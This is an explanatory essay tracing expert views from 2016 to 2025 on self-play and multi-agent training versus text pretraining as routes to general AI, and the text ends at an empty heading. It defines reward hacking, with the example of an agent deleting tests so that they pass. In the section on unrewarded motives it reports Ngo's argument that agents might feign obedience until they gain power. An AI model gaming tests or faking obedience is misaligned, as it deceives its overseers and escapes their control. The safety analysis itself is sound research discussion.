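# How expert opinion on multi-agent and pretraining routes to general AI shifted, 2016 to 2025

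## Background: two ways to train a general AI

A general AI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about how to train one, and over the past decade the leading laboratories have favoured two different methods. The first is to have learning agents compete, so that each agent's progress makes the task harder for the others. Between 2016 and 2019, systems that learned largely in this way beat professional players at Go and at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and many leading researchers thought the same method might produce a general AI. The second is to train a very large model to predict human text. Most leading labs committed to this method after 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. From 2024, the labs added a large amount of trial-and-error learning to text prediction, which brought back part of the first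 method.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time. This sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

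The agent tries actions without being shown the right one, and the training algorithm makes those that led to high reward more likely. In a board game, the only reward may be a 1 for winning, which arrives after dozens of moves, and the algorithm has to spread the credit over all of them, good and bad.

An RL environment is any setting with actions, consequences and a score, such as a game, a coding project or a simulated office. The score is the weak point because an agent can earn a high one in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that makes a program's tests pass by deleting the tests earns the same reward as one that repairs the program.

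In self-play, a learner trains against a current or past copy of itself. Multi-agent training is the broader term for several learning agents training together, each forming part of the others' environment. The agents need not be copies or rivals, since a cooperative team can share one reward. This kind of training is difficult because, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey of self-play, the environment looks unstable to every agent. A tactic that used to win can fail once the others have adapted.

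That instability is what attracts supporters of the multi-agent route. When one agent adapts, it creates a new problem for another, so no designer has to invent one. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) named this self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. Supporters hope the challenges will get steadily harder, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this.

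### Learning from text

Pretraining needs no opponent and no score. Developers collect a very large body of mostly human-made text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train a model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training minimises the sum, over the whole collection, of

−log p(next token | earlier tokens).

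If the logarithms are to base 2, the sum is in bits. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds 1 bit to the sum, and if it gave one in a thousand, the token adds about 10 bits. The correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next in the text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) classes this training as behaviour cloning, meaning that the model learns to continue text the way people did. Researchers have also fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's error to its size, its data or the computing power used to train it.

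Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Developers commonly start by fine-tuning the model on human-written examples of good answers, then use RL. In the older form of this RL, an episode is a single step in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response, and gets one score, often from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a newer form in which the model takes many actions in a row, such as calling a search engine or running code. It sees only part of the situation and is rewarded for finishing the task or for making progress. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which are pretrained language models trained with further RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

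So the pretraining route has had RL inside it for years. What it has mostly lacked is an adversary that learns.

### Why an equal opponent teaches more

Chess ratings illustrate the arithmetic behind the case for such an adversary. Under the Elo system, a player who faces an opponent rated D points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), which is the chance of winning if draws are ignored. For a gap of 800 points, that chance is 1/101, or about 1%.

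How much can a learner get from one result? At most, the uncertainty that the result removes. For a game with win probability p this is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is largest, at exactly 1 bit, when p is one half.

| Opponent's lead in Elo points | Learner wins | Average information in one result |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 400 | 9% | 0.44 bits |
| 200 | 24% | 0.80 bits |
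| 0 (an equal copy) | 50% | 1 bit |

The learner loses 99 games in 100 against an opponent rated 800 points higher. These losses are almost certain, so they reveal almost nothing about which moves were bad. A win is very informative but rare, so the learner needs twelve or thirteen games against this opponent to get as much information as from one game against an equal.

The formula is symmetrical, so a learner gains just as little from an opponent 800 points *weaker*. A beginner therefore learns little from a fixed opponent, an improving player learns more while the games are close, and the signal fades again once wins become routine. A copy of the learner improves whenever the learner does, so the games stay close. OpenAI's October 2017 post *Competitive Self Play* described this as an environment that is "always the right difficulty". In the accompanying paper, Mordatch (2017) and co-workers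 at OpenAI made the same point, that an environment full of agents at a given skill level is correctly pitched for that level. They also claimed that competition can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment itself. In their simulated sumo game, for example, the rules amount to pushing the other robot out of the ring.

A game of self-play yields at most 1 bit and may take hundreds of moves. For pretraining, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the yield at roughly 3 bits per token for most of the run, and each token takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. That figure is rough, since the sanity check behind it divides GPT-4's approximate storage capacity by the number of tokens in its training data, which measures how much the model could learn more than how much it did. But the gap is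 wide enough that a rough figure will do. Self-play solves the problem of setting the right difficulty, but each bit still takes a lot of computation. Its defenders can fairly reply that some bits are worth more than others, since knowing whether a plan works is usually more useful than knowing which adjective a writer chose.

The other limit is that Elo ratings rank every player on a single scale, which doesn't work for games that game theorists call non-transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors. In such a game, two copies of a learner can cycle through the same strategies forever, each winning half the games and getting a full bit of information from each one, without improving against new opponents. OpenAI's wrestling agents had a related problem. They learned to counter one opponent and failed against new ones,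 until the researchers trained each agent against several rivals, including versions from earlier in training. This is why self-play usually means playing against past copies as well as the current one.

### RL, competition and teamwork

Discussions of this history often run together three practices, because all of them involve "agents" and two of them involve RL.

RL of any kind is the broadest category. A lab that rewards a language model for writing code that passes tests is doing RL, but the model has no opponent. People or other software supply the tasks, and they have to supply harder ones once the model has mastered those.

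The term "multi-agent route" covers only the narrower case in which competition between learning agents creates new tasks. An agent's next problem is harder because another agent has just improved.

Developers can also put already trained models into teams whose members split a job or check each other's work. The team may achieve more than any member could alone, but its members need not learn anything from working together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists large multi-agent collectives as one possible path from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, a change of paradigm and AI that improves itself. Such a collective starts with agents that already have human-level ability, which the multi-agent route was supposed to produce.

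The word "multi-agent" doesn't help tell these apart. Within one chapter, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) uses it for software agents that negotiate on behalf of users (a field that dates from the late 1980s), multi-agent RL, and groups of language models. A better test is where the next task comes from. By that test, neither the return of RL since 2024 nor the spread of AI teams is a return to the multi-agent route. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of RL for language-model agents, which excludes traditional multi-agent RL.

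### How anyone can tell what experts thought

The record of expert opinion on these routes is patchy, and the different kinds of evidence fail in different ways.

Published arguments are the best evidence of expert opinion because they carry dates and give reasons, and nobody can revise them afterwards. But few people wrote them. The same five researchers wrote OpenAI's 2017 post on self-play and the paper behind it, and four DeepMind researchers wrote the autocurriculum paper. When those two labs changed direction, much of what looks like the opinion of the field changed too. Lab researchers also write for reasons other than to share their views. OpenAI's post ends by inviting people who want to work on self-play to apply for a job. Fortune (2025) observed that later predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that general AI was near help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of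 spending on hardware and power.

A lab's staffing would be harder to fake than its writing, but labs seldom publish how many people work on what. That job advertisement is evidence that OpenAI wanted more self-play researchers in 2017, but it doesn't show what share of the lab they made up.

Later recollections fill some gaps but deserve the most suspicion. People recalling the years before GPT-3 now know how it turned out, and those who favoured the approach that succeeded have more occasion to reminisce. Private emails later released in a lawsuit are free of this hindsight, since their writers did not know what would happen. Memories of what "everyone" believed are less reliable than other memories, because researchers misjudge even their colleagues' current views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 that asked language-processing researchers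 for their own views and their guesses about the views of others. A large majority wanted the field to draw more on neighbouring disciplines, and they greatly underestimated how many of their peers agreed.

Dated forecasts can be checked against events, but they rarely specify how general AI will be built. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers who answered surveys in both 2016 and 2019 gave high-level machine intelligence even odds of arriving by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second. Their forecast moved fourteen years later during the best years of the multi-agent route, when it produced a series of famous victories. The victories may not have impressed them, or something unrelated may have caused the shift, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

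Among surveys that ask about methods, the one in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) comes closest to asking about these two routes. In 2012 and 2013, it asked four groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 170 respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6% and large-scale datasets with 35.5%. Evolutionary algorithms got 29.0% and swarm intelligence 13.6%. RL, self-play and pretraining were not on the list. Reading "large-scale datasets" as a vote for pretraining or "swarm intelligence" as a vote for multi-agent training would be a stretch, and both routes use neural networks. Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the particular options,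 which they included partly to get people thinking before the question about dates.

The more recent AAAI survey, from 2025, does not directly compare the two routes either. About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. By then "current approaches" included RL on language models as well as pretraining, so the result does not measure opinion on pretraining alone, nor does it show which approach the doubters preferred. The survey's questions on multi-agent systems were about teams of language models, and 51.5% of respondents thought that multi-agent designs were essential for sustainable AI. The survey did not ask about multi-agent *learning*, but the chapter's text says that multi-agent RL "seems to lack any clear unifying vision or direction", which is the opinion of that chapter's contributors.

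No published survey seems to have measured whether researchers favour competition between agents or pretraining as a route to general AI. Any claim such as "most experts favoured self-play in 2018" is therefore an inference from papers, talks and what a few labs did.

The existing surveys also have problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, notes that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part, and that a change of wording can shift the answers substantially. Van der Weij notes that of the 475 people who answered the AAAI survey, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies. The published arguments for both routes, however, came overwhelmingly from company labs, so where surveys and published arguments disagree about what experts believed, the reason may be that they reflect the views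 of different experts.

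## The case for self-play and competition among agents, 2016 to 2020

DeepMind and OpenAI published most of the case for the multi-agent route, based on results from games. The most persuasive results came from four systems. Two of these began by imitating human players, which affects how much of their success can be credited to self-play.

### The game results

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. DeepMind had first trained a network to predict skilled players' moves in about 30 million positions. The network then played against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who was winning, and during a match the two networks guided a search through possible continuations.

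AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games and started from only the rules and random moves. Before each move it searched ahead using the network's current guesses, and the search usually found a better move than the network alone would have picked. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, so the next search started from better guesses. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Leibo and colleagues point out that it rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of human Go, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own.

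OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side can only partly see. It too started from random play, and it played about 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against past versions. After ten months and the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. It did not learn by imitating human players, but OpenAI's engineers helped it by giving it points for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, because a win at the end of a 45-minute game is too rare a signal for a beginner to learn from. They also restricted the match to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

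DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player runs an economy and an army at once. It first learned by imitating recorded human games, which was enough to rank it above about 84% of ranked players. After multi-agent training, the October 2019 version ranked above 99.8% of them.

Plain self-play would have struggled here, because StarCraft is non-transitive. An early attack beats a player who has spent everything on the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and the economic player outgrows the defender. DeepMind therefore trained a league with three kinds of member:

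- Main agents had to do well against everyone, including frozen copies of past agents, and they met most often the opponents who were beating them.
- Main exploiters played only against the main agents and looked for a hole in their play, even with a strategy that any other opponent would crush.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league had in common.

DeepMind regularly reset exploiters to their imitation-trained starting point so that they would search for new weaknesses in the main agents. An exploiter was useful as long as it could beat the main agents through a weakness they had not yet fixed, even if it was not a good all-round player.

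Only AlphaGo Zero, then, made the case in anything like pure form, in a game with exact rules and nothing hidden.

### Turning computing power into data

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and research director of OpenAI, made the argument most plainly in two talks in 2018. *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) records his central claim: "Self-play gives you a way of converting compute into data." Good data was hard to get, while processors kept getting faster. A system that plays itself keeps producing new games, always at the right difficulty, for as long as it has processors to run on. Sutskever thought that even a very simple environment could produce behaviour of unbounded complexity this way. He then asked whether self-play could lead all the way to general AI, but called the question speculative.

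Sutskever expanded on this speculation in a 2018 lecture at MIT, *Ilya Sutskever: OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*. He said the human brain grew fairly quickly in evolutionary terms because survival had come to depend on dealing with other people, which rewards a slightly larger brain. A society of agents might put the same pressure on its members. OpenAI's Dota bot had gone from random play to beating top professionals within months. He argued that if general intelligence emerges from such a society, and if the Dota experience carries over, the agents' competence should rise very rapidly.

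That forecast was about speed and included no date. For dates, people used figures from *AI and Compute*, an OpenAI analysis from May 2018. It found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Computing power grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, at the top of the trend. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years. Doubling every two years would have given roughly a sixfold increase over the same period.

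Anyone who extended the line in 2018 was therefore extending it from a self-play system. That should have prompted some caution, since self-play did turn compute into data, as Sutskever described, but used most of its compute to generate games. For each board game, MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, used 16 chips for training and 1,000 to play the games, according to DeepMind figures quoted by the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan.

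Two years before GPT-3, a questioner at MIT asked Sutskever about language models. He agreed that the technology was far from great, but predicted that larger and deeper models would go "surprisingly far" without any particular innovation. Sutskever was the best-known advocate of self-play and already expected a lot from the rival method, so sorting researchers of the time into two camps is a little artificial.

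### Who supplies the problems?

The manifesto by Leibo and colleagues focuses on the tasks that agents learn from. They imagine a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. Once a learner finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones produces the ordinary game, which has occupied people for millennia.

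DeepMind's researchers thought their single-agent work was stuck. They had trained agents to navigate mazes and pass memory tests in 3D simulators, but each further advance required somebody to design more simulators. The manifesto calls this bottleneck the "problem problem". An autocurriculum avoids it, and also makes agents explore even if their designers gave them no drive to do so. Cooperation can start an autocurriculum too, as when a village hires watchmen to stop theft and then has to find a way to supervise them.

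In their manifesto, Leibo and colleagues concede that competition among agents may not produce enough variety. Competing agents can cycle through the same strategies, and other animals have competed for as long as humans have without building anything like a civilisation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped these cycles because their long cultural memory lets one innovation build on another. By this account, competition needed a store of accumulated knowledge. A large collection of human text is such a store, though the manifesto does not draw that conclusion.

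Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, was more ambitious and also more critical of self-play. Jeff Clune, of Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, used the term "AI-generating algorithm" for an algorithm that learns how to produce general AI with as little human design as possible. It would search for the network's architecture, learn the learning algorithm itself, and generate the training environments. Clune was optimistic mainly because evolution had already produced general intelligence once, but also because learned features had replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision.

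On the third task, generating environments, Clune departed from the approach behind the game results. Self-play in Go or Dota will never produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the world around the players never changes. POET, an algorithm from Clune's group, changes the world as well, starting with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot does well enough, the algorithm copies the course with small changes and keeps the copy only if it is neither too hard for every robot in the population nor too easy for any of them. The algorithm also moves robots between courses, so a robot that learned on one course may replace a robot stuck on another. But POET could only vary things like hills, gaps and tree stumps, and Clune acknowledged that it could never create a door or a chess set.

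Clune thought this path somewhat more likely than hand-building to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He also described nearly the whole field as working instead on separate building blocks of intelligence, such as better memory or attention. The idea of competing agents had strong support in a few places in the late 2010s, but his account suggests it was not the consensus.

Richard Ngo, a research engineer at DeepMind in the years before 2020, told the physicist Stephen Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that the most notable thing in retrospect was how little language work the lab did, and that most of that work used language to steer agents inside simulators. He said the leadership believed that intelligence required "grounded, embodied data", meaning experience of acting in a world. The multi-agent team held this belief most strongly, and after AlphaGo it reasoned that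 the next step was more complex environments for agents to play in. Ngo was speaking after language models had succeeded, but in 2020 he too had thought the multi-agent route fairly plausible.

### Hide-and-seek

The best experiment on whether competition leads to general skills came from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a physics simulation. Each game had random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

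Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. After that, each hider received +1 at every step if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earned nothing for touching a box.

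| Phase | Games played so far | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away, seekers chase them |
| 2. Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| 3. Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| 4. Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
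| 5. Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| 6. Surf defence | Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge, but the agents then learned box surfing. This depended on a quirk of the simulator, which let an agent move while holding the box beneath it, even with its feet off the ground. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers hoped to see large forts. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

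This is strong evidence that competition can generate a sequence of new tasks, but it doesn't establish whether the agents learned anything they could use elsewhere. Sutskever had said in 2018 that nobody had yet taken an agent out of self-play and tuned it for a useful task that couldn't otherwise be solved. Baker and colleagues tried a modest version of this by giving hide-and-seek agents further training on five new tasks. They compared these agents with two baselines, one that learned each task from scratch and one that had first trained alone with a "count-based" reward for reaching situations it had rarely seen.

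| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the count-based baseline |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
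| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as learning from scratch, reached slightly more slowly |

Three small wins out of five is a weak result, especially since the tests used the same kinds of objects, actions and senses as the game. The hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games doing something close to shelter construction, but this didn't improve their performance on the shelter construction test.

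Baker and colleagues also compared agents from each of the six phases, and the results were worse for the thesis. On lock and return, performance rose with every phase, and phase 6 agents did 20% better than phase 1 agents. But on the two building tasks, phase 1 agents, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as the later ones. At object counting, phase 1 agents did best, and later agents lost the ability. The researchers attributed this to the agents' skills being "entangled", so that further training could reuse what the agents had learned to perceive but not what they had learned to do.

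### Were the games too small?

In January 2024, Irpan agreed that self-play had turned compute into data, but only under narrow conditions. It needed a game-like setting with at most a few hundred different entities, a true score that was neither too easy nor too hard to earn, and a simulator that could reset easily and run faster than real time. Elsewhere it "sputtered and died". Go meets these conditions, but a year of an accountant's work takes a year to run, can't be reset, and has no formula for the true score. Irpan did think that something like self-play might start to work for language models, with one model generating text and another scoring it.

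Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, put it more bluntly in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), telling Patel that the years of RL on games were "a misstep" that early OpenAI shared. He had wanted something more like an accountant, and did not see how games would lead to one. His own project at the time trained an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed too, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward. He now thinks it lacked the knowledge a network picks up from pretraining.

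Karpathy's two complaints are not quite consistent. If the web-page agent failed for lack of pretraining, then a more realistic task did not solve the problem, and training from scratch was a bigger mistake than choosing games. His verdict also covers much more than self-play, since it includes the Atari games of 2013 and after, in which agents had no learning opponent.

Defenders of the multi-agent route replied that the environments were too limited. Baker and colleagues expected more diverse environments to produce more general skills, and one of their own results supports this. The agents went through all six phases when the game had random walls and rooms, four when it had no walls, and only two when it had no walls and one agent per side. Baker and colleagues also accepted that the game as built would probably never produce a seventh phase.

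This reply undercuts part of the appeal of competition, which was that nobody would have to design ever richer worlds. If self-play works only in a rich world, somebody has to build that world. Clune saw this and proposed automating the work, but researchers had so far done this only for obstacle courses and similar demonstrations. When someone at MIT asked Sutskever about the simulated worlds that agents would need before they could work in the real one, he answered that agents would learn general skills there, such as negotiating and persisting, and would go on learning after they left. The hide-and-seek transfer tests are evidence against that hope, but they used one small game and a network of 1.6 million parameters, tiny even by the standards of 2019, so they leave open what much larger networks would have done in much richer worlds. DeepMind partly tested this in *Open-Ended Learning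 Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (July 2021), for which it trained agents on multiplayer games in a vast range of generated 3D worlds. The agents could then make headway in games they had never met, including hide-and-seek, though only inside the same simulator.

### Motives that nobody rewarded

Some researchers worried about what goals a general AI would have if competition produced it. Clune worried that agents from a world "red in tooth and claw" might become violent and deceptive because those traits help in a fight. He also worried that somebody might build such a world anyway if it looked like the faster path. Ngo (2020) developed the concern into an argument in *Multi-agent safety*.

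One argument about training agents through competition starts from what made the method attractive, which is that the most interesting behaviour is not what the designers reward. Agents competing for virtual food, for example, may work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions to get more of it. The designers care about those abilities and use the food only to make the agents compete. The reward function therefore gives the designers little control over what the agents come to want. Adding a penalty for bad behaviour does not help much, because it is unclear what counts as bad behaviour in a made-up world whose tasks have no value of their own.

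Ngo argued that some motives, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, are useful in almost every situation, so training reinforces them throughout. The developers then briefly fine-tune an agent for a real job, such as running a company, in which they do not want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent can do well by giving up the old motive, or by keeping it and concluding that the best way to get resources in the long run is to act obedient until it has more power. In either case it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a goal that a very long period of training has reinforced.

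Ngo's remedy was to teach the agents obedience early, during the long competitive phase. Humans would give them instructions inside the simulation and reward them heavily for following them. These instructions would often conflict with the agents' existing goals.

A commenter replied that the remedy could fail in the same way as the fine-tuning. An agent that already wants to survive and gather resources could learn to follow instructions because doing so serves those ends, without ever valuing obedience for itself. Ngo granted the concern but expected the problem to be much less severe with the remedy. Fine-tuning for a job might come 99% of the way through training, and obedience lessons perhaps 20%, when motives are less settled. He added that instructions can target the unwanted motives directly, which running a company does not. Another commenter pointed out that agents might obey only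 to avoid dying in the simulation, and would have no reason to obey outside it.

The hide-and-seek agents support the first step, since they learned to use tools without any reward for it. The later steps rest mainly on the analogy with human evolution. Hide-and-seek gives some reason to doubt them, because if the agents' skills barely carried over to a new task, their motives might not carry over either. But Ngo's argument is about general AI, and an agent whose learning does not carry over is not general, so this doubt offers little reassurance.

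In a January 2021 follow-up, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo called multi-agent training one of the most dangerous ways to build general AI. Competition with other humans plausibly gave people much of their talent for deception and their desire for power. He suggested that a system that learned to answer questions would probably be safer and less inclined to pursue its own goals.

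## The case for pretraining on human text, 2020 to 2023

In December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun, told the NIPS machine-learning conference that intelligence was like a cake. In the version that Synced (2019) quotes, most of the cake is unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The icing is supervised learning, which learns from labelled examples, and the cherry is reinforcement learning.

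LeCun (2017) estimated how much information a learner gets per sample from each kind of training. Reinforcement learning gives a few bits for some samples, because rewards are rare, and a human label gives between 10 and 10,000 bits. Predicting the hidden part of an input gives millions of bits, though LeCun warned that they are unreliable. His example was predicting the next frames of a video, not text.

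Only a minority of researchers favored unsupervised learning in practice. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) recalled that it had long looked like the right way to learn but a waste of time for anyone who wanted results soon. In 2017 the language researcher Richard Socher advised people to label data for a week rather than spend a month on an unsupervised problem.

### The scaling laws

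OpenAI's researchers gave the minority position a formula in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given enough data and training time, the loss (the average prediction error per token) followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. A model 100 times larger has its loss multiplied by 100^−0.076, or about 0.70, so its loss is about 30% lower. Doubling the size cuts the loss by 5%, and halving the loss takes a model roughly 9,000 times larger.

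Increasing model size, data and computing power brought poor but steady returns. The trends in loss showed no sign of bending over more than six orders of magnitude, so a lab could estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it. However, these trends do not predict what a model with 30% lower loss will be able to do.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to spend a budget. With ten times the computing power, a lab should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Several labs followed this advice until DeepMind corrected it two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

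L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here D is the number of training tokens and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. The best policy was to increase model size and data in equal proportion. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla used the same computing power as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

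The two teams' results differ partly because Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, which make up a large share of a small model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) showed that this choice, together with their use of small models, roughly accounts for the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed part of the gap to how the earlier team lowered the learning rate during training, but changing that did not reproduce the gap in the 2024 experiments.

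The correction left the case for scale intact but made text scarcer. If a lab's computing budget grows a thousandfold, it needs about six times as much text under the old rule and about 32 times as much under the new one. Self-play had been attractive mainly because it could generate its own data, which pretraining cannot do.

### What GPT-3 could do that game-playing agents could not

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each played one game, and the hide-and-seek agents needed further training for each new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a single model, GPT-3, could take on many tasks without further training. The user describes the task in the prompt, sometimes with worked examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters.

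GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat systems fine-tuned for those questions that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word after seeing its definition once. Larger models in the same family gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

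GPT-3 still did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading-comprehension tests. Some test questions had appeared in its training data, though Brown and colleagues found this made little difference on most tests. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training data. The distinction may not matter to a user, but it matters for general AI, which would have to handle tasks that nobody has written about.

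In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed out that training GPT-3 took only about twice the computing power that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero. The systems' training data, rather than this twofold difference, explains why AlphaGo Zero played Go while GPT-3 translated, did arithmetic and wrote verse.

### Gwern's argument

Gwern's essay gives the fullest early case for the pretraining route. It starts from the idea that people's writing depends on logic, causality, physical common sense and knowledge of other people, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting the writing must eventually learn those things too. Gwern illustrated this with rough figures for the error per character:

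| Bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3 to 4 | Words and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Sentences that start to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| 0.7 | Human-level prediction |

Early progress takes little training because letters and common words occur everywhere, but later progress takes much more because the remaining mistakes are rare. Choosing "he" or "she" at random for a woman called Janelle raises a model's prediction error by less than 0.02 bits per character of text, though any human reader would notice the mistake. Mistakes of reasoning, such as describing a dead person in a story as alive, raise it even less. Gwern concluded that "the last bits are deepest", since only understanding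 can remove this remaining error.

According to the scaling hypothesis, a simple network that is large enough and trained on varied enough data will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all of the data. A small model can manage by memorising sums, but a table of every sum on the internet would be enormous, and at some point learning to do arithmetic becomes easier.

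Gwern had doubted this argument for years and listed the reasons. Any perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but that doesn't mean a real model will become intelligent. It might need more text than exists, or use all its capacity to memorise facts. GPT-3 was evidence against the worst of these fears because the loss kept falling as forecast and new abilities appeared. But Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and could not say what the next model would learn.

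GPT-3's loss was roughly a quarter lower than GPT-2's, falling from about 2.3 to 1.73 nats (units based on natural logarithms), which is close to what the scaling law gives for a model about 117 times larger. Gwern wrote in the essay that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. The smaller improvement in prediction makes the gain in abilities more surprising, and it makes forecasting abilities from the loss look even harder.

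### RL researchers who changed course

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who invented some of the most widely used RL algorithms, told the podcast TalkRL that GPT-3 left him "blown away by how smart it was" and that he decided the next frontier was to make language models useful. He remained interested in RL, but a programmer can write the reward function for a simulated game, while most real work requires a person to judge what the AI did. Pretraining also only taught a model to imitate its training text, and RL from human feedback could give it a better objective.

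Schulman's work on WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions by searching the web, comes close to a controlled test of pretraining. OpenAI had tried early on to train agents to use a web browser, in the project that Karpathy later said had failed for lack of pretraining. Schulman said the project had come far too early. OpenAI returned to the idea in WebGPT with a pretrained language model, and it worked. But OpenAI had also switched from raw pixels to text, so pretraining may not fully explain the success.

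Irpan, whose main interest was robot control, had expected the supply of human labels to hold back progress. He thought reward functions had the same problem, because someone has to check that an agent isn't cheating. He changed his mind because models that learn from unlabelled text largely avoid this problem. He had revised his forecasts before people began experimenting with GPT-3, so the model prompted his essay more than it changed his view.

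For both researchers, giving up on RL from scratch did not mean giving up on RL.

### Was the environment the bottleneck?

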